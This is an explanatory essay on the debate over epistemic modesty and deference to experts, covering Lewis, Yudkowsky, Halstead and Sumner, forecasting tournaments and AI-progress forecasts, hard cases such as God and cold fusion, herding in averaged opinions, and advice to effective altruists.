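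Lewis compares the best contrarians to venture capitalists, whose bold guesses are right more often than chance but still usually wrong. Some may only have been lucky, since a search for people with several big wins will always find a few who won by chance. Suppose a consensus is normally right 95% of the time, but one particular contrarian is right 30% of the time when she disputes it. When she objects, your confidence in the consensus should fall to 70% or less, but you should still bet on it. Lewis thinks she should also bet on the consensus, even if a 30% chance of a major discovery makes her idea worth years of her time.

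The 30% is invented, and nobody in the discussion had a real figure. One commenter said that Yudkowsky and his circle had a very strong record. Another replied that Yudkowsky tended to bet against the scientific consensus and admitted to an "amazing bet-losing capability". The same commenter said that the economist Bryan Caplan nearly always bet with the consensus and had won every time. Yudkowsky describes betting $25 at even odds that physicists would never find the Higgs boson, after experiments had ruled out 90% of its possible masses. They found it in the remaining 10%, and he decided to trust physicists more on such questions.

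Lewis thought that Yudkowsky's book contained only two successes, both weak. In one, about the Bank of Japan, Yudkowsky had taken his argument from a recognised authority. The other was a medical treatment tried on one person. Lewis added that specialists in animal consciousness, quantum mechanics and free will were usually unimpressed by the answers that rationalists (the community around LessWrong) gave in their fields. Another commenter said that this didn't match their experience of talking to physicists. Lewis conceded that the specialists might be unimpressed either because the rationalists were overconfident or because the rationalists were right and the fields were in poor shape. Many of these questions may go unanswered for decades, so they are of little use for judging anyone's accuracy.

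The researcher Carl Shulman, whom both sides respected, was more measured. He credited Yudkowsky with some striking successes but thought he overestimated how often whole fields are dysfunctional. Shulman thought Yudkowsky had done enough checking on quantum mechanics, since the physicists all know one another's arguments and none claims to have a secret one. He had not seen Yudkowsky take anything like that care on nutrition.

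### What forecasting tournaments add

Forecasting tournaments score their participants. In tournaments studied by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, some people, whom he calls superforecasters, beat the average participant year after year. A critic of Yudkowsky's chapter suggested that he enter a tournament, and noted that a careful combination of many people's forecasts beats almost every individual, which favours modesty. A defender of the chapter answered that superforecasters exist and can know that they are.

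The defender's point is a sound objection to Rule M but not to Lewis's view, because Lewis never said everyone is a peer. According to the critic, Tetlock estimated that an ordinary participant's predictions were 10 to 30 times less useful than a superforecaster's. A modest superforecaster can therefore ignore most people but still defer to the combined forecast of other superforecasters.

The two sides also disagreed about extremising, which means pushing a combined forecast further from 50%. It improves the forecasts of ordinary crowds but makes those of superforecasters worse. The critic thought that superforecasters had already made this adjustment by learning from one another, since peers with separate evidence can make each other more confident, as under Upco. Yudkowsky's side suggested that superforecasters may instead ignore weaker forecasters and so reach more extreme numbers. Both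 explanations fit the result, so it doesn't show which is right.

Yudkowsky and Tetlock also differ on the outside view. Yudkowsky thinks it fails in new situations, where you can't tell which past cases are comparable. Tetlock advises people to look for comparisons even when an event seems unique, and to combine them with reasoning about the case itself. *Book review*, a 2017 post on *Inadequate Equilibria*, sides with Tetlock, partly because he knows more about forecasting, which is itself an argument from epistemic modesty.

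### Can one bad argument disqualify an expert?

Lewis wants you to decide who your peers and superiors are before you look at what they think about the question. Halstead objects that their reasoning on the question is also evidence of how reliable they are. In a later Forum post, Halstead imagines that you have picked Geoff and Hilda as equally good judges of whether sleeping pills work. Geoff then makes a homeopathic argument about the pills. Lewis would let you trust Geoff less on sleeping pills if he had made such an argument about another medicine. Halstead sees no reason to ignore the same mistake when Geoff makes it about sleeping pills.

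This may look like favouring your own opinion, but Halstead replies that he demotes Geoff because Geoff's reasoning is bad, not because he thinks it is bad. He agrees that he shouldn't demote Geoff if he is wrong about the reasoning. The distinction is real, but in practice it does little to prevent people from wrongly demoting experts, because people who misjudge an expert's reasoning don't know that they have.

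Lewis had answered an earlier version of the objection in 2017. He said that when you disagree with a peer, you should lower your confidence in your reasons instead of your opinion of the peer. His example was a crank who thinks that there are no more real numbers than whole numbers. Mathematicians all disagree, so the crank concludes that they are fools. If you think less of everyone who disagrees with you, you entrench your errors, because you no longer trust anyone who could correct you.

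A simple calculation supports both Halstead and Lewis. Suppose you are 80% sure the pills work. You think Geoff is equally likely to be a good judge, who is right 90% of the time, or a poor one, who is right half the time. He says the pills don't work. By Bayes's rule, your credence that they work should fall to 63%, and your probability that Geoff is a good judge should fall from 50% to 34%. So Halstead is right that disagreement is some evidence that the other person is a poor judge. But if you start out 99% sure, your credence falls only to 98%, while your probability that Geoff is a good judge drops to 18%. An overconfident person who follows the same rule barely changes their mind but thinks much less of Geoff, which is the entrenchment Lewis fears.

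Geoff is also an easy case, because medical experts reject homeopathy and you can demote him on their authority. Cases where you have only your own assessment are harder. Halstead finds supervaluationism, a theory about vague words such as "heap", extremely implausible. He would demote its defenders on this question, though he grants that many of them are cleverer than he is and have studied vagueness for longer. Lewis says if supervaluationism were the consensus among specialists, Halstead should accept it.

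Halstead pointed out that whole fields do go badly wrong. In the 19th century, he said, almost all the world's most intelligent philosophers were idealists, who held that reality is fundamentally mental. Lewis replied that knowing this afterwards doesn't help you tell which fields are wrong today, and that breakaway schools of thought have an even worse record.

### AI as a test case

Halstead also raised the example of AI. In 2017, effective altruists tended to worry more about the dangers of advanced AI than AI researchers did. Halstead thought many of the researchers' arguments were very weak, but modesty seemed to push him towards their view anyway. Lewis accepted this and said he would move towards the more sceptical researchers even if their arguments didn't persuade him, because non-experts who follow the experts usually do better than those who don't. Yet elsewhere in the same discussion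 he called AI the rationalists' "one big win". Halstead later doubted that AI researchers were the right people to ask when human-level AI would arrive, since they had shown skill at AI research, not long-term forecasting.

The forecasts that have since come due support that doubt, though they concern the speed of progress rather than the danger. In 2022, 169 superforecasters and subject experts joined a tournament on long-term risks to humanity. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, on which the two groups were about equally accurate overall. On AI, both expected too little. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities they had assigned to the scores that AI models went on to achieve on three standard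 tests:

| Test | Subject experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (knowledge of many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |

Superforecasters also did worst in an earlier contest, which the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran between 2021 and 2023. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), the best calibrated forecasts came from Steinhardt and the combined crowd on Metaculus, a public forecasting site. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored forecasts against 18 months of more recent progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated that progress most, AI experts underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it.

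Some outsiders also expected too much. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario published in 2025, described very rapid AI progress. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that real progress had been about 65% as fast as the scenario predicted. They raised that estimate to about 75% in July.

Lewis counts both superforecasters and subject experts as possible superiors, and on this topic the subject experts were the better guides. But anyone who adopted the experts' average view would still have underestimated the pace of AI progress, and asking more experts wouldn't have corrected an error that most of them shared. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, attributes the successful forecasts of AI capabilities to people who took trend lines seriously even when the results sounded like science fiction. Yudkowsky recommends this kind of reasoning about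 the question itself. But forecasting capabilities well doesn't make someone a superior on every question about AI. Nardo finds that the technical predictions in *What 2026 Looks Like*, an earlier scenario by Kokotajlo, held up but the political and cultural ones mostly didn't.

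## How do you defer in practice, and what should effective altruists do?

Lewis's rule of thumb is to believe what the expert class agrees on and stay unsure where it is split. This is easy on matters that any standard textbook covers, but harder when several groups could claim to be the experts.

### Which experts?

*In defence of epistemic modesty* includes two awkward cases. If someone had asked in the early 1940s whether anyone would build explosives many orders of magnitude more powerful than existing ones, Lewis expects that explosives experts would generally have said no. The physicists on the Manhattan Project, the secret American programme to build an atomic bomb, would have said yes. The other case is the existence of God. Most people believe in God and most philosophers don't, but most philosophers of religion, who spend the most time on the arguments, do.

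You can't choose between these groups without some judgement about the question itself. To prefer the physicists, you have to know that the answer depends more on atomic nuclei than on chemistry, which already takes some physics. Shulman made a similar point in the Forum comments. Even if you know that a type of argument has a good record, you have to understand a dispute fairly well to tell whether either side is using it. Lewis accepts that nobody can start from a pure outside view. He compares deference to scientific instruments, which now supply much of our knowledge although people first had to rely on their senses.

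Lewis also suggests choosing between the two groups by finding out whether they have talked and, if so, which of them changed their minds. If they haven't talked, you can look for a third party that had access to both. The American and German governments, for example, both acted as if the physicists were right. Lewis thinks this kind of investigation may still improve your accuracy more per hour than studying the physics.

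A commenter on LessWrong replied that a layperson who tried this during the war would have learned nothing useful and might have got shot. The commenter thought a little physics would have helped more, since it takes little study to see that a large, positively charged nucleus could fly apart. The secrecy is peculiar to this example, as the commenter partly admitted, and it is much easier to see which clues mattered now that everyone knows the bomb worked.

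Lewis's most general fix is to use your own judgement about which considerations bear on a question and how they connect, but to defer to experts about how much weight each deserves. Suppose astronomers dismissed space travel while the first rocket scientists thought it possible. Both groups agreed on the acceleration a spacecraft would need but disagreed about whether anyone could produce it, and astronomers had no special knowledge of that. Someone who had split the question into these two parts would know to ask the rocket scientists about the second. Halstead later gave similar advice about climate change, which was to ask climate scientists what will happen to the climate, philosophers how to think about future costs, and economists about the best way forward.

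This repair is a large concession, because people often disagree about how the considerations connect. In Lewis's own example, a Christian apologist could agree with scientists that Jesus is unlikely to have risen from the dead naturally, but argue that the question is whether he rose supernaturally, which makes philosophers of religion the right experts. Lewis admits in a footnote that choices like these "offer plenty of fudge factors". You can adjust them until modesty gives the right answer about past cases, or the answer you already favoured about present ones.

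People can also defer badly to a well-chosen field. A commenter under Halstead's later post described Silicon Valley investors who cited economists on discrimination in competitive markets without understanding the relevant papers. The commenter also thought educated Americans treat anyone with a medical degree as an expert on nutrition, how viruses spread through indoor air and how to ration medical care. People who pride themselves on their modesty may be especially slow to notice such mistakes, because they think they have already settled whom to trust.

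Some checks are harder to fudge. Rice, in *Epistemic deference*, suggests closely checking a random part of a person's argument, looking at their record in bets and predictions, and seeing how they do in fields you know well. Sumner, in *You can’t have it both ways*, would leave the choice to a prediction market, where people bet on what will turn out to be true. Traders know less physics than physicists, but they have a financial reason to find out which physicists to ask. A market could have worked for the Higgs boson, but it won't work for the existence of God, because nobody can settle the bets.

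### Putting numbers on God and cold fusion

Shulman suspected that in hard cases Lewis would either reach absurd credences or quietly abandon strong modesty. Lewis responded by publishing rough credences for five claims and leaving readers to judge.

| Claim | Lewis's credence | His main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| God exists | 0.1 | Intelligent and well-informed people tend to be atheists, but some excellent thinkers are religious |
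| People have libertarian free will (free choices that prior causes don't determine) | 0.1 | A sizeable minority of philosophers and other intelligent people believe it |
| Jesus rose from the dead | 0.005 | Christianity is a small part of the range of possible theisms, and historians and similar experts count against it |
| Cold fusion has occurred | 0.00001 | Scientists overwhelmingly reject it, and its supporters look like poor judges |
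| Extrasensory perception (ESP) is real | 0.000001 | Scientists and educated opinion are strongly against it, and its researchers have a bad record of prediction |

The figure for God is relevant to one of Yudkowsky's objections to modesty. He once asked a defender of modesty to state the view precisely. The defender compared each person's brain to a black box that produces opinions, and thought that nobody should assume their own box is better than average. Yudkowsky asked why he didn't then believe in God, as most people do. The man replied, "Just no." Yudkowsky argues that averaging everyone's opinion would give a credence in God of perhaps 80%, and that anyone who rejects that figure is trusting their own reasoning over the majority's, which modesty was supposed to forbid. He adds that you can't avoid this problem by deferring only to elite scientists, who are mostly atheists, because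 believers could just as well defer only to their priests.

Lewis bases his 0.1 credence in God mainly on the trend among better judges, which he extends as in the fable of the epistemic fall. He doesn't take a headcount or assess the arguments for God. He mostly discounts the number of believers because people tend to pick up their religion from one another, so their errors are correlated. This makes the number weaker evidence for God, but not evidence against. He also discounts philosophers of religion because believers may be more likely to enter that field.

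So Yudkowsky is wrong that a modest person must either believe in God or give up modesty. You can judge for yourself who is reliable while setting aside your own view of the question. The result is not entirely convenient for Lewis, who describes himself as "pretty Atheist". Shulman thought a credence in God as high as 0.1 should perhaps change Lewis's behaviour, for instance by leading him to fund or do theological research in the hope of finding something of infinite value. Lewis replied that virtually no theists recommend this.

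Yudkowsky's point about priests is harder to answer. A believer could follow Lewis's procedure, treat philosophers of religion as the experts, discount academic atheism as a habit that scholars pick up from each other, and arrive at a credence of 0.9 that God exists. Lewis could defend his own weights, but only by relying on his own judgement. His figure therefore shows only that a modest person can be an atheist.

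The smallest figures raise a different problem, because plain averaging rarely produces them. Suppose that one in a thousand of the people whose judgement you respect has a credence of 0.5 in ESP. Even if everyone else is at zero, the average is 0.0005, which is 500 times Lewis's figure of one in a million. To reach his figure by averaging, he would have to give those believers no more than two millionths of the total weight. He says he counts a small fraction of reasonable believers in ESP, so he must either be discounting them almost entirely or using a rule that lets a large majority outweigh a few dissenters far more than averaging does, as multiplying odds can. A commenter on the Forum thought the figure was too low for other reasons, because scientists may dismiss a taboo subject without examining it and because ESP covers several phenomena, only one of which has to be real.

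### When everyone copies everyone

Deference can also damage the pool of opinion that modest people rely on. Suppose Adam still gives the oak a credence of 0.8, while Beatrice has averaged her 0.4 with his and now reports 0.6. Charlie, another peer, looks at the tree and gets 0.4. If he averages his own figure with the two he hears, he ends up at

(0.8 + 0.6 + 0.4) / 3 = 0.6

but the average of the three impressions is

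(0.8 + 0.4 + 0.4) / 3 ≈ 0.53

Charlie has counted Adam one and a half times, because half of Beatrice's reported credence came from Adam.

The error gets worse as more people join. Suppose seven more peers arrive one at a time, each with an impression of 0.4, and each averages it with all the credences reported so far. They all end up at 0.6 too, although the average of the ten impressions is only 0.44. Adam's opinion keeps half the weight however many people disagree with him, because he spoke first and didn't update. A newcomer would see nine people at 0.6 and reasonably mistake this for a strong consensus.

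If everyone only deferred to others, nobody would find new evidence or discover that the experts were wrong. Lewis compares deference to index funds, which save investors the work of valuing companies but do well only because other people still do that work.

A commenter on the Forum simulated the trade-off with a crowd that guesses a cow's weight one person at a time. Each person announces

guess = *D* × (crowd's average so far) + (1 − *D*) × (own observation)

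where *D* is how much they defer. The more people deferred, the more slowly the crowd approached the true weight. Individual guesses were most accurate when everyone set *D* at about 78%. But if the rest of the crowd deferred less than that, any one person did better by copying the average outright. People who each tried to be as accurate as possible would therefore push the group into deferring too much. The commenter had not published the simulation and warned that the results depended on its assumptions.

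### Saying one thing and betting on another

Lewis's remedy is to keep two credences. He says you should usually tell people your impression, because they need it to combine opinions correctly, but act on your all-things-considered credence. If Beatrice had reported her impression of 0.4, Charlie would have reached 0.53. The people guessing the cow's weight could likewise announce their own guesses and still bet on the average.

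This also allows a modest person to do original research by arguing in public that the experts are wrong while still betting on the consensus. The work may be worthwhile if one of many such attempts is likely to succeed. Lewis concedes that few people may be able to spend years on an idea they expect to fail, and that great discoveries may require overconfidence. In that case, he would want level-headed people to evaluate what the overconfident researchers find.

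Lewis's role model is Scott Sumner, the economist Yudkowsky sided with on the Bank of Japan. Writing on Econlib in 2016, Sumner described himself as a "worker ant" who nudges his profession towards the truth by reaching his own conclusions independently of the consensus. But he thought that if he were made dictator, he should carry out the consensus policy instead of his own. A reader asked whether he would still do this as head of the US Federal Reserve, with a crisis like 2008 beginning and nearly all economists against him. Sumner said he would, because he wouldn't want some unnamed economics blogger to be able to overrule the Fed, and learning that he was the blogger shouldn't change his mind.

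Halstead found this attitude "deeply strange". He thought that if Sumner sees no objective reason to prefer his own view to that of Paul Krugman, an economist who disagrees with him, Sumner should either become agnostic or stop treating Krugman as a peer. Lewis answered that Sumner would become agnostic if he had to bet, and uses his own impression only in his work. That position is coherent, but Sumner's is slightly different. He wrote in a follow-up post that neither of his two beliefs ranks above the other and that there is no answer to which one he really holds. Lewis does rank them, calling the all-things-considered figure his actual credence. Lewis and Sumner would still act in much the same way.

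The remedy depends on listeners knowing which credence they are hearing. Claire Zabel (2017), in *Comment on 'In defence of epistemic modesty'*, welcomed the distinction between impressions and all-things-considered views but noted that hardly anyone outside the effective altruist and rationalist communities makes it. She would most like people to report both, but if they report only one, she would prefer their impression. She worried that calls for modesty lose this nuance as they spread and lead people to report only their all-things-considered view, which is the least useful to others. Lewis agreed that this was a risk but thought the harm would be limited because most people are far from modest.

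Another commenter noted that people also treat donations as a sign of what the donor believes. If you give to a charity because others do, the next donor may count your gift as an independent vote for it. A reader on LessWrong pointed out that someone who argues for one view and acts on another may look insincere unless they explain both. Reporting both credences solves most of this in a written discussion, but a donation can't convey both.

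### Do people defer too little?

Experiments support Lewis's belief that most people are not modest enough. Morin, Jacquet and colleagues (2021), in *Social information use and social information waste*, reviewed the research on five kinds of task. Their abstract counts 45 studies in which adults gave too little weight to what they could learn from others, and four in which they gave it too much. (The main text lists only three clear exceptions, or five with ambiguous cases, and these include studies that found no bias.)

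In a typical task, you estimate the height of Mount Everest, see a stranger's estimate and revise your own. If you have no reason to think either of you knows more, you should move halfway to theirs. In all 40 experiments of this type that Morin and colleagues tabulated, people moved less than halfway in at least one condition. In another experiment, 20 of 55 participants always refused to look at free information about other people's choices that would have helped them. People in these tasks learned well from evidence that didn't come from others, so general stubbornness doesn't seem to explain these results.

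A more recent experiment, *Developmental differences in social information use under uncertainty* (2025), found that people gave a peer's estimate an average weight of 0.37. With that weight, Adam would move from 0.8 to about 0.65 instead of 0.6. If he has just one peer, and their errors are independent and their skill equal, as assumed earlier, his error variance would be only about 7% higher than with equal weights.

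The laboratory tasks are also more favourable to deference than the disputes Lewis cares about. Participants usually know that the other person is a random member of the same group and that both of them are trying to be accurate. They don't have to decide whether explosives experts or physicists are better guides. But Morin and colleagues cite vaccine refusal and climate change scepticism as signs that people also neglect good information outside the laboratory.

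Some of this neglect may benefit the group. *Cultural diversity and wisdom of crowds are mutually beneficial and evolutionarily stable* (2021) presents a model in which people who learn from others need a variety of independent opinions. In the model, those who stick to their own views are less accurate but gain influence because others listen to them. If the model is right, making everyone defer more could do harm, which is another reason to keep reporting impressions.

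### Advice to effective altruists

Lewis thinks that effective altruists and rationalists are too confident in dealing with outside experts and too deferential to their own leaders.

Lewis complains about people who announce the solution to a famously hard problem without a firm grasp of the basics, which he thinks is common in topics such as free will, population ethics and macroeconomics. He doesn't object to short summaries for other members of the community, even if a specialist would find them incomplete. But he thinks anyone who claims to have discovered something new to the world should be very worried if specialists say their field already discusses it widely. He therefore searches the literature and asks experts before he trusts an apparent discovery outside his own field. He imagines one group that spends six months deriving a scoring rule already published in a well-known paper,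 and another whose evaluation produces worthless data because nobody looked up how to design a study.

This advice doesn't depend on strong modesty. Even someone who gives their own opinion far more weight than Lewis would allow has reason to do a literature search, because it takes little time compared with six months of wasted work.

It is less clear how common the problem is. Lewis was reluctant to single out particular people's work, and one commenter asked him for five cases in which the community should defer more. His most specific example in the comments was MIRI's work on decision theory, the study of how to choose rationally. He relied on the opinions of a handful of academic specialists who had seen the work, and said they were lukewarm at best and that one considered it sloppy. A defender replied that new ideas can take decades to spread between fields, and recommended two recent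 papers as better introductions than the older material. Lewis said he was not a decision theorist, had not studied the arguments in detail and was trying to contact more people who had.

Among effective altruists, Lewis saw "agreement approaching fawning obeisance" to a few thought leaders, which would combine the disadvantages of arrogance and deference. If two hundred people copy a leader's opinion, an outsider should count them as roughly one opinion, and if the leader is overconfident, all of them are too. Lewis thinks members overestimate how far their leaders surpass other experts, and underestimate how far an intelligent amateur is from being able to contribute to a field.

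A commenter who questioned this description asked which beliefs everyone had supposedly adopted from the leaders. Even utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that produces the most well-being, had prominent critics within the movement. The commenter also thought the charge fit poorly with the movement's reputation for being combative, and saw only occasional excessive deference inside particular cliques. Another commenter added that effective altruism attracts utilitarians, so members could share an outlook without having copied it. Lewis offered no survey or count to support his description, and the commenters were also relying on their own impressions.

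In the longer term, Lewis advises effective altruists to specialise. He calls the community "a briar-patch of dilettantes", whose members know a little about many subjects, and wants them to become experts. He thinks it takes years to have anything useful to say on the hardest topics, and that the few people the community admires can't cover them all. The commenter who doubted his description asked what this means for a typical member who has never studied free will or quantum mechanics in depth and probably shouldn't. By Lewis's rule, that person should defer to specialists outside the community, even if everyone they know is confident of the answer.
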